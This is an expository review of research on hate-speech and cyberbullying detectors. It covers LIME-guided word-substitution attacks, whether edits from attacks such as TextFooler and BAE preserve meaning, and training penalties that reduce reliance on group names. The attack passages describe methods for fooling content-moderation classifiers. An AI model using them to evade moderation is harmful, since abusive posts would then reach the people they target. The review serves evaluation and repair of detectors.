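In an invented ten-word post, LIME scores one word at 0.60, another at 0.30, two at 0.05 and the other six at zero. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.19, and two of the ten words score higher than that, so the degree of explainability is 0.20. If detector A averages 0.20 over all its test posts and its accuracy falls from 90% to 54% under attack, its robustness is 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60 and its resilience is 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3.0.

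Now compare it with an invented detector B, which loses much less accuracy but whose LIME scores are spread over more words.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 54% | 81% |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Degree of explainability | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Attack resilience | 3.0 | 1.8 |

A scores better than B on attack resilience, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes under attack. Dividing by explainability penalises B for having more high-scoring words, which is strange for a measure of resilience. The preprint's results section also states the ratio the other way round, as explainability divided by robustness, which would give A 0.33 and B 0.56 and reverse their order. Robustness by itself, read alongside ordinary accuracy, is a better guide to how well the detectors withstand attacks. Accuracy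 is needed because a detector that calls every post harmless is useless but has a perfect robustness of 1.0, since no edit can change its answer.

The degree of explainability is harder to defend. Here are three more invented sets of scores for a ten-word post:

| LIME scores | Standard deviation | Degree of explainability |
|---|---|---|
| One word at 1.0, nine at 0 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Five words at 0.2, five at 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
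| All ten words at 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Most people would find the first detector easiest to understand, because its decision comes down to one word, yet it gets the lowest value. The third gets the highest possible value, although its scores do not distinguish between the words. So the measure captures how evenly the scores are spread across the words, not how well a person could understand or predict the detector. It also does not measure whether the scores are faithful. If LIME credited the wrong two words in the first example, detector A would still get 0.20.

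### Is there a trade-off?

Classifiers that LIME describes accurately are plausibly easier to attack with LIME, because a linear model that fits the classifier well is a good guide to which words to change. But the degree of explainability does not measure how well LIME's model fits. A detector that reacts to a single word has very low explainability by this measure and is also very easy to fool by editing that word, whereas a trade-off would make it hard to fool.

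The claim is based on three kinds of network. If explainability and robustness were unrelated, ranking three detectors on each would still produce exactly opposite orders one time in six. A second dataset adds little independent evidence because the three designs are the same.

The three networks also differ in ways that could affect robustness directly. DistilBERT has a different architecture and was trained on far more text than the other two, so it may cope better with an unusual word for reasons unrelated to its LIME scores. *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* found that word edits fooled detectors up to 88% of the time and character edits up to 44%, and that detectors based on language models, such as CyberBERT, were more resistant to both. It also reports that a detector's architecture and the way it turns text into numbers made a significant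 difference.

Another problem is that LIME is part of both the attack and the measurement. If LIME finds the important words in an LSTM but misses some of them in DistilBERT, the attack will waste edits on unimportant words in DistilBERT, which will look robust even if better-chosen edits could easily fool it. This could well happen, since LIME often missed part of the two-token shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT. Attacking the same classifiers with words chosen by occlusion, by gradient length and at random would help check for this. If LIME's choices did no better than random ones on DistilBERT, DistilBERT's high measured robustness would show little beyond LIME's failure to find the important words.

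Small edits to a text can also change how LIME ranks its words. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes an attack that uses such edits to change LIME's explanations. On two measures, the attack changed the explanations 128% and 101% more than LIME's own randomness did. In one tweet from a hate-speech dataset, "thinking" rose from fifth place to first, while "liberals" fell from first to second. A measure calculated from LIME scores could therefore differ between two versions of a post that readers would consider the same.

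The limit of 100 characters makes it harder to apply the results to longer posts. In a ten-word insult, the single edited word may be the only sign of hostility. A long rant usually contains several, so the detector might still flag the rant if any one of them were changed. But long posts also give an attacker more words to change.

A better test would hold the architecture constant. For example, researchers could train 20 DistilBERT detectors on the same data with different random starting weights and training settings, and check whether the more explainable ones lost more accuracy under attack. They could also repair a detector by reducing its reliance on the words LIME identified, then attack it again. Kumbam and colleagues did not repair and retest any of their models, so the study cannot show that lowering explainability, or acting on LIME's findings, makes a detector more robust.

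### Do the edits preserve meaning?

Tests of adversarial robustness count every wrong answer on an edited text as a failure of the classifier, which is fair only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Designers of word-substitution attacks have usually argued that their edits do. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that succeeded against BERT and against convolutional and recurrent networks. They reported that its edits preserved the meaning, the grammar and the label people would assign.

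Morris and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" two texts were, and that people may call two long texts similar if only a few words differ. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and an older attack's averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike".

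Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of news topics and Yelp reviews. They then showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each attack, each highlighted within a short passage. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on the claim that it preserved the meaning.

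| Attack | Success rate, news / reviews | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% / 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% / 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% / 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% / 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If 24% of substitutions are valid and each is independent of the others, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about a 6% chance, and a text with three has about a 1% chance. They weighted these chances by the number of words each attack changed, and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid and about 1% of BAE's. This is how they reached their main result, that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve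 meaning.

That figure depends on the assumption of independence, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They argue that the true number of valid attacks is probably even lower, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence than each change separately. But the true number could also be higher, because some texts may be easier to reword than others, so that good substitutions cluster together. In the extreme case, where each text's substitutions are either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid however many words it changed. Even that would be far below what the attack's success rate suggests. Asking people to rate whole edited texts would have settled how many attacks were valid.

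Chiang and Lee looked for the cause. They examined 4,140 news texts edited by PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Only about 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms in a wrong one. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some contexts, for example, but "I highly urge it" is not something a film reviewer would write. (This classification relied on software to identify the senses, so it contains some errors.)

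A related problem is that the automatic checks some attacks use to filter out bad substitutions can miss changes in meaning. A common check converts the original and edited texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Chiang and Lee found that one widely used program for doing this rated texts with antonyms about as close to the original as texts with synonyms. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler also compared each new version with the previous one, so a text could drift far from the original in small steps. Comparing every version with the original cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on reviews.

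TextFooler's success rate fell further when Morris and colleagues tightened its limits until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. It dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Some small changes still worked, and one BERT classifier changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive when "film" became "films". BERT is far more robust to synonyms than the original success rates suggested, but concluding that it is robust in general would be too strong.

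### Do the edits preserve the label?

A text's meaning can change somewhat without changing its correct label, which is what a classifier's accuracy is measured against. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd, but most readers would probably still take it as praise.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate on edited texts.

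Participants' accuracy varied widely between attacks. They gave the correct label 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the originals, 74.8% for PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, where guessing would give about 50%. The ratings by Hauser and colleagues put the attacks in the same order. The two studies suggest that TextFooler usually damages the meaning of a review but rarely changes its label, and that BAE often destroys both. An accuracy drop caused by TextFooler is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the 4% estimate implies.

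All of these studies used news or reviews, and hate speech may be more difficult. The most influential word in a hateful post is often the insult, and replacing it with a milder word can make the post merely rude. LIME makes this more likely because it directs the edits to the words on which the label depends. The detector would then be right to change its answer, but the robustness measure would count this as an error. For detector A, suppose that 20 of every 100 edited posts are no longer hateful and that A correctly calls them harmless. Counting those answers as correct raises its accuracy under attack from 54% to 74% and its robustness from 0.60 to 0.82. To find out how many edited posts are still hateful, researchers would have to ask people to label them without seeing the originals.

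### When such attacks are useful

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that edited texts also need to look natural, because fake news or phishing emails fail if readers become suspicious. Their participants identified 60.3% of the edited texts as altered by a computer. Naturalness matters less for abuse, because an insult can hurt even if its wording is clumsy, and its writer may not care whether anyone notices the edit. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared documents, whose readers know that someone has altered them and don't mind.

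The findings about bad synonyms also do not apply to misspellings, which readers can often correct without effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that change individual characters because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them. But spelling checkers don't protect a detector unless they correct the text before it is classified.

Attacks are also worth running even when many of the edited texts turn out to be invalid. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure how well a detector handles posts that people have reworded to get past it, and those people can check that the new version still has the meaning they want. Kumbam and colleagues are right that developers should test for this before deploying a detector, and that they can use explanations to decide where to start. Chiang and Lee criticize the earlier attacks but credit them with exposing faults in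 the methods and helping lead to better ones.

For debugging, a handful of valid examples may be more useful than a high success rate. Hauser and colleagues prefer an attack that succeeds 10–20% of the time with valid texts and a good analysis to one that succeeds 80–90% of the time with nonsense. A developer could use LIME to choose which words to change, discard every edited post that people label differently from the original, and look for patterns in the posts that still fool the detector. If most of them involve one insult in an unusual spelling, the developer can try to repair that specific fault, perhaps by training on similar examples. The developer then needs to attack the repaired detector using new LIME scores, because the detector may now rely on different words, and an adaptive attacker would look for those.

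## Hate-speech detectors that react to the names of social groups

Kumbam and colleagues looked for weaknesses in hate-speech detectors but did not fix any. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that their detectors reacted to group identifiers such as "muslim" and "gay". To fix this, they penalised the reaction during training, then counted how many harmless texts the new detectors flagged. Other researchers have since rerun the study and tried to do without the list of words it depends on.

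### Why training data link group names to hatred

Abuse is rare on most platforms. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so someone who labelled 10,000 random tweets might find as few as ten abusive ones. Researchers therefore often search for words and topics that attract abuse. These searches find many abusive texts but leave out most of the harmless texts that contain the same words.

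One widely used collection of tweets contains so many sexist remarks about women as football commentators that "football" and "sport" occur almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and ran it on 500 random tweets containing one of the two words. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most about 5% were. The same problem occurs with the names of social groups. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, so a classifier that treats the word as a sign of abuse will usually be right on that data.

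Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found a similar imbalance in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

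To repair this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. This raised the AUC (also called AUROC) on artificial sentences about different groups from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the gain did not come just from more data.

Random sampling does not prevent the problem if the source is skewed. Kennedy and colleagues used a random sample of 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, where hate speech is common enough to find without keyword searches. They also used sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

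### Choosing the 25 words

Kennedy and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on the Gab posts. This model gives each word a single weight, so they could see which words counted most towards the hateful label. From these they picked 25 that identify a group in a broad sense, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "black", "women", "white", "race" and "religion". For Stormfront they kept the ten that also ranked high in models trained on posts from that forum.

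They then trained BERT on the Gab posts and used an explanation method to score the words in the test posts. The 20 highest-scoring words included "Jews", "islam", "mexican", "muslim" and "homosexuality", as well as several slurs.

To measure the effect on harmless texts, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 words in equal proportions. They assumed that none of the articles were hateful, apart from quotations, so every flagged article counted as a false positive. BERT flagged 22% of them. One text it wrongly flagged said that, for many Africans, "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black."

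The simplest fix is to delete the 25 words from every text before giving it to the classifier. With the logistic regression, this raised accuracy on the news articles from 75.6% to 89.7% but lowered the F1 score on Gab from 59.6 to 53.4. The drop is unsurprising, since the classifier no longer had the words that named the group a post was about.

### Sampling and occlusion

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a detector that still used group names but did not treat them as hateful on their own. They needed a score for the word itself, which plain occlusion does not provide because its result depends on the rest of the sentence. In a film review that says "not interesting", for example, removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score.

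Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed sampling and occlusion to deal with this. A language model replaces the words next to the one of interest with other plausible words, many times over. For each new version, the method runs the classifier once with the word present and once with a blank token in its place:

score of word w = average over sampled contexts c of: [ s(text with c and w) − s(text with c, w blanked out) ]

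In the hate-speech study, s is the network's raw score for "hateful" minus its raw score for "not hateful", before conversion to a probability. An s of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The invented numbers below show how the method might score "Muslim" in the sentence about the neighbours' bread, replacing one word on each side.

| Sampled version | s with "Muslim" | s with "Muslim" blanked out | Difference |
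|---|---|---|---|
| The Muslim women baked bread for us | 1.9 | −1.5 | 3.4 |
| Our Muslim friends baked bread for us | 0.9 | −1.9 | 2.8 |
| Some Muslim men baked bread for us | 2.6 | −1.1 | 3.7 |

The average score is 3.3, so "Muslim" pushes the classifier strongly towards "hateful" whatever words are next to it. If the score were high only next to an insult, averaging over other neighbouring words would lower it. Words further away are not changed, so the score still depends partly on the rest of the sentence.

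Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. On a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, their word scores correlated at 0.63 with the weights of a simple linear model, compared with 0.22 for plain occlusion. Their phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of how positive the phrases were, compared with 0.41. These comparisons test plausibility more than faithfulness, so the behaviour of the repaired classifier is better evidence for using the scores in a repair.

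### Adding the scores to the loss

The repair is explanation regularisation with a desired score of zero for every listed word, and α sets the strength of the penalty:

total loss = label loss + α × sum over listed words in the text of (score of word)²

In the bread example, α = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 3.3², or about 1.1. The label loss for giving a harmless sentence a 0.83 probability of being hateful is about 1.8, so both terms matter. With α = 1.0, the penalty is about 10.9 and dominates the label loss. Because the score is squared, halving it removes three quarters of the penalty.

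The penalty also applies to hateful posts that the detector already gets right. If "Muslim" scores 3.3 in such a post, training will reduce the word's influence there too, and the detector has to find its evidence elsewhere, for instance in an insult or in the combination of the insult and the group name. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that their scores leave room for such combinations, because the sampling removes much of the effect of the surrounding words. A penalty on plain occlusion scores discourages any influence of the word, including its influence in combination with an insult. (Penalties based on human rationales work in the other direction as well, by raising the scores of words that people mark as reasons.)

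Training used only five samples and five neighbouring words to save time. One pass through the Gab data took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for ordinary training and 13 minutes with the penalty on plain occlusion.

### What the penalty achieved on Gab

Kennedy and colleagues trained each version ten times with BERT. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags.

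| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9 ± 1.7 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Words deleted | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
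| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

Deleting the 25 words cut false positives on the news articles from 22% to 10%, and the strong penalty did no better. Someone who cared only about those false positives could delete the words and skip the explanation method. But the strong penalty better preserved the detector's ability to find hate speech. It lowered F1 by 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 for deletion, at nearly the same accuracy on news. The weak penalty didn't lower F1 but achieved less than half of the improvement on news.

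The recall figures overstate the benefit of the penalty. Of the 372 hateful posts in the Gab test set, the version with deleted words caught about 224 and the version with the strong penalty about 258. But the precision figures imply that the strong penalty version also flagged roughly 36 more harmless posts, so some of its extra recall comes from flagging more posts overall. Lowering the threshold of the other version might have had a similar effect, and the study does not compare the two at matched thresholds.

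Many of the ranges in the table overlap, but they show standard deviations, which measure how much single runs differ. An average over ten runs varies only about a third as much. Measured against that smaller variation, the strong penalty's 12-point gain on news is clearly real, as is the weak penalty's 6-point lead over deletion in F1. The weak penalty's 1.6-point lead over plain BERT could easily be chance. A developer who trains only one detector could well get a worse result on news with the weak penalty than with plain BERT.

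The news results come from the detector's decisions, so they show that the penalty did more than lower the listed words' scores. In the new ranking, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" fell 773, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20, which makes sense for a detector of dehumanising language. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection to hatred, also rose by 5,606 places. The penalty only discourages reliance on the listed words, so the network may replace them with other shortcuts.

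The news test has two further limits. Its articles contain exactly the words that the repair targeted, so it cannot show whether the detector treats other groups fairly. Journalists also write very differently from people on forums. When Kennedy and colleagues trained detectors on Gab and tested them on Stormfront, the F1 score was 42.8 for plain BERT and 39.2 with the strong penalty. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, the penalty raised the score from 53.8 to 56.8, with standard deviations of about 4 to 5 points. So the repair reduced one kind of false positive without making the detector reliably better at finding hate speech on an unfamiliar forum.

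### The 2021 reproduction

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran most of these experiments with code adapted from the original. They did not test the strong penalty on Gab.

| Data and version | F1, original | F1, rerun | News accuracy, original | News accuracy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, plain BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 70.5 ± 4.7 |
| Gab, words deleted | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 84.4 ± 3.2 |
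| Gab, penalty at 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 74.6 ± 5.7 |
| Stormfront, plain BERT | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 56.5 ± 1.7 | 92.3 ± 4.1 | 91.9 ± 2.6 |
| Stormfront, words deleted | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 92.5 ± 3.4 | 93.5 ± 3.2 |
| Stormfront, penalty at 1.0 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 4.5 | 95.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.8 |

On Gab every score was lower, but deletion again gave the larger gain on news and the penalty again gave the best F1. On Stormfront the penalty did not help with the news articles. Accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 91.9% for plain BERT, which wrongly flagged only about 8% of the articles and so left less room for improvement.

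Purohit and colleagues counted the Stormfront improvements as reproduced, although their own accuracy on news had fallen. They said they could not confirm that the penalty gives higher recall than deletion on Gab, because their scores were lower overall. Yet their recall was 66.2 with the penalty and 56.0 with deletion, a bigger gap than in the original results. They describe ten runs but also mention that they lacked time to repeat the penalised version, so their standard deviations may come from fewer runs than they appear to.

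They also tried a new set of tweets, where the strong penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 and the penalty on plain occlusion raised it to 69.1. These gains are surprisingly large for reducing the influence of a few words. The report does not explain them or give those detectors' false-positive rates on news.

### What happens when the list is wrong

Someone has to decide which words to penalise, and the 25-word list has obvious gaps, such as "immigrant" and "disabled". Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested how much such gaps matter. They trained misogyny detectors on English tweets and ran them on artificial sentences, half hateful and half harmless, such as "I hate all" or "I love all" followed by a word for women. They calculated the AUC separately for each word and averaged the results.

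With the original list, the penalty raised the AUC from 71.0 to 78.1, where 50 is chance. Removing "woman" and "women" from the list lowered it to 68.6, slightly below plain BERT. On real tweets in this study, the penalty also reduced the F1 score for hateful tweets, from 70.2 for plain BERT to 60.5 with the full list and 43.7 with the shortened one. The results varied greatly between runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but a developer who forgets a group cannot count on the penalty to protect it.

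### Finding the words automatically

Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, had software compile the list during training. Scoring every word in the vocabulary by sampling and occlusion would take far too long, so the software starts with a cheaper measure:

false positive proportion of a word = harmless texts with the word that the classifier flags ÷ all texts with the word

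A word becomes a candidate if this proportion is high in at least seven of the last ten checks. Only about 0.2% of the vocabulary meets this condition. A harmless word can have a high proportion just because it appears next to the word that causes the errors, so the software then scores the candidates by sampling and occlusion and drops those with low scores.

Training has three stages of 1,000 steps each. The network first trains normally while the software builds the list, then with a penalty on the listed words, and finally without it. The penalty is proportional to the network's error on each text, so it has little effect on hateful posts that the network already classifies correctly.

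On Gab, the software found 12 of the 25 words on the manual list, including "muslim", "jews", "gay" and "black", and added 20 others. Some of the additions, such as "immigrant", "migrants" and "african", fill gaps in the manual list. Others, such as "nazi", "terrorist" and "traitor", may be legitimate evidence of hate speech. The software missed words such as "transgender", "homosexual" and "women". Cai and colleagues explain that it looks only for words that cause errors, and some of the missed words mostly led to correct decisions on Gab. But a word that leads to correct decisions on Gab for the wrong reason can cause errors on other data. The penalty also lowered the scores of the missed words by more than half, probably because BERT represents words with related meanings in similar ways.

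The penalty lowered the F1 score from 48.6 for plain BERT to 44.9 with the manual list, but only to 48.0 with the automatic list. These scores are much lower than in the original study, at least partly because only about 10% of the test posts were hateful, compared with 23% there. With the automatic list, recall still fell from 59.2% to 52.5%, so the detector missed more hate speech. Cai and colleagues did not test their detectors on news articles, and their evidence for fewer false positives comes from the proportions they tracked during training.

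Their results also cast doubt on whether the original penalty improves detection. At α = 0.1 with the manual list, F1 on Gab changed relative to plain BERT by +1.6 in the original study, +4.1 in the rerun and −3.7 in theirs. The three studies differ in test sets and training schedules, but developers can't count on the penalty to improve detection.

### Spreading attention more widely

Attanasio and colleagues did away with the list entirely. They reasoned that a token whose attention weights favour only a few tokens is more likely to act as a shortcut, because its meaning hardly depends on the sentence. They measured this with entropy, which is high when the weights are spread evenly:

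entropy of token i = − sum over tokens j of: aᵢⱼ × log aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. In a text of four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. (The published method smooths the weights first, which makes the difference much smaller.) The new loss rewards high entropy for all tokens:

total loss = label loss − α × sum over layers of (average entropy of the tokens)

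On the English misogyny data, the entropy method raised the AUC on artificial sentences from 71.0 to 80.1 and left the F1 score on real tweets about the same, at 70.8. The penalty with the full word list did slightly better on two related measures, which compare sentences about one group with sentences about the others (76.6 against 75.2). The entropy method's results also varied less across ten runs, with a reported standard deviation of 13%, against 37% for the word penalty.

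The other two datasets give weaker support. On Italian tweets, plain BERT, the penalty with machine-translated words and the entropy method all had AUCs between 45 and 49, so none of them could distinguish hateful from harmless artificial sentences. On a collection of English tweets with many different targets, the entropy method raised the AUC from 69.4 to 74.3. But its F1 score for the hateful class of artificial sentences was 67.5, and a detector that labelled every sentence hateful would score 66.7. The average F1 over both classes was only 40.1, which means that the detector flagged nearly all the harmless sentences, probably because 88% of the training tweets were hateful. The method improved the ranking of the sentences, but anyone using the detector would need to choose a new threshold.

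The dispute over attention weights showed that they are poor explanations, but that objection matters less here because the method uses the weights to change how the network trains, and the AUC and F1 scores measure whether the change worked. The objection does apply to a second use that Attanasio and colleagues propose, listing the tokens with the lowest entropy as likely shortcuts. For the English misogyny data, the list included "girls", several insults and "trying". The researchers advise treating such lists as a starting point for debugging and not as complete.

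### Masking words across four platforms

Replacing suspicious words with a neutral mask token is close to deleting them, and it has worked well in later studies. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared repairs on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, training on one platform and testing on the others. Two annotators sorted the 200 tokens most closely tied to the hateful label, separating slurs and insults, which are real evidence, from group identifiers and from incidental words such as "people" and "RT" (retweet).

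Ramponi and Tonelli found that masking group identifiers consistently reduced false positives on posts that mentioned minority groups, and did so better than the other methods they tried. But masking also made detectors less accurate on unfamiliar platforms, much as deleting the identifiers had lowered F1 on Gab for Kennedy and colleagues. Ramponi and Tonelli concluded that robustness was hard to achieve either by treating such words or with general-purpose methods alone. Deletion and masking take so little effort that an explanation-based penalty should have to perform better to justify its use, and so far its advantage is better recall. Larger comparisons, such as *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), could show whether other explanation methods would make better penalties.

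The problem persists in commercial products. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they wrongly flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services also missed hateful posts that used coded language and named no group. Penalizing a classifier for relying on group names does not help it catch these posts.

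## Sixteen explanation methods tested for finding and reducing bias

Kennedy and colleagues used a single explanation method, sampling and occlusion, to compute their penalty on group identifiers. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, by Yifan Wang, Mayank Jobanputra and colleagues (September 2025, revised February 2026), compares sixteen variants of other methods. In separate tests, explanations worked for flagging single predictions that depend on the group a comment names, but failed for choosing the fairest of several detectors. When used to reduce bias during training, they helped on some measures of fairness and not on others.

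### The comments, the detectors and the methods

The comments come from Civil Comments, which Ravuru and Srivastava also used, and a similar collection called Jigsaw. Wang and colleagues studied race (black and white people), gender (women and men) and religion (Christians, Muslims and Jews). For each category, they kept only comments that name a single group, and they left out comments with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. The race test on Civil Comments used 2,000 comments about each group.

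The researchers trained two networks on this task, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. They also used three language models without further training, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, prompting each with a yes-or-no question about whether a comment was toxic. They made six more versions of each trained network using standard methods for reducing bias, such as balancing the groups in the training data. For the language models, they wrote three more prompts, including one telling the model not to rely on stereotypes.

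Most of the explanation methods were described earlier: attention weights, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Kernel SHAP. DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods, compares the network's response to the text with its response to a neutral reference. For the gradient methods and DeepLIFT, the researchers tested both the average and the length, which they call the L2 version. They also tested occlusion with the sign of the score ignored.

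They used only each explanation's scores for the words that name the group. Sensitive token reliance is the score of such a word or, if there are several, the score furthest from zero.

### Measuring unfairness

Individual unfairness is how much the classifier's probability changes when someone swaps the group named in a text for another:

individual unfairness = | f(text) − average over the other groups of f(text with that group swapped in) |

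where f is the probability of the label the classifier gave the original text. Suppose a detector gives "My Muslim neighbours baked bread for us" a 0.83 probability of being toxic. With "Christian" the probability is 0.15 and with "Jewish" it is 0.71 (all three numbers are invented). The average of the two swapped versions is 0.43, so the individual unfairness is 0.40, or 40 on the percentage scale that Wang and colleagues use.

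The formula can miss unfairness when there are three groups. If the original scored 0.60 and the other versions 0.30 and 0.90, the average would also be 0.60 and the formula would give an unfairness of zero, although each swap moves the probability by 30 points. Swapping words is also a rough test, because a comment about fasting during Ramadan makes little sense with "Christian" in it. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) uses similar swaps on predictions about court cases and treats them as an empirical stand-in for strict counterfactual fairness, which would require a full causal model.

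Group disparity compares error rates across all the comments about each group:

disparity = sum over groups of | the group's rate − the average of the groups' rates |

If a detector wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments about one group and 20% about another, the average is 16%. Each group is 4 percentage points from the average, so the disparity is 4 + 4 = 8 points. The researchers calculated this disparity for accuracy, false positives and false negatives. With three groups, the sum can exceed the largest gap between any two of them, which is partly why the religion figures tend to be higher than the race figures.

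A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another. The table shows results for race on Civil Comments. The middle column shows results for a BERT model whose training data included copies of comments with the group swapped.

| | BERT | BERT, swapped training data | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.38 | 76.83 | 69.55 |
| False-positive disparity | 0.50 | 5.88 | 7.13 |
| False-negative disparity | 10.04 | 18.45 | 13.25 |
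| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 | 2.55 |

None of the standard repairs improved every measure. Training on swapped copies nearly removed individual unfairness but made both disparities much worse. This can happen because comments about black people and comments about white people differ in more than the group's name, so a detector that ignores the name can still make more mistakes on one set than the other.

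### Flagging biased predictions

To test the first use, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between sensitive token reliance and individual unfairness across a single detector's predictions. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The table gives the correlations for race on Civil Comments. Its last column gives comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness defined as the average drop in the label's probability after masking the highest-scoring words.

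| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3 4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Gradient length | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and the length-based scores did best on Qwen3 4B. Averaging the gradient made it ineffective, as it had when Bastings and colleagues searched for planted tokens in BERT. Attention did poorly on Qwen3 4B but surprisingly well on BERT, given its poor record as an explanation.

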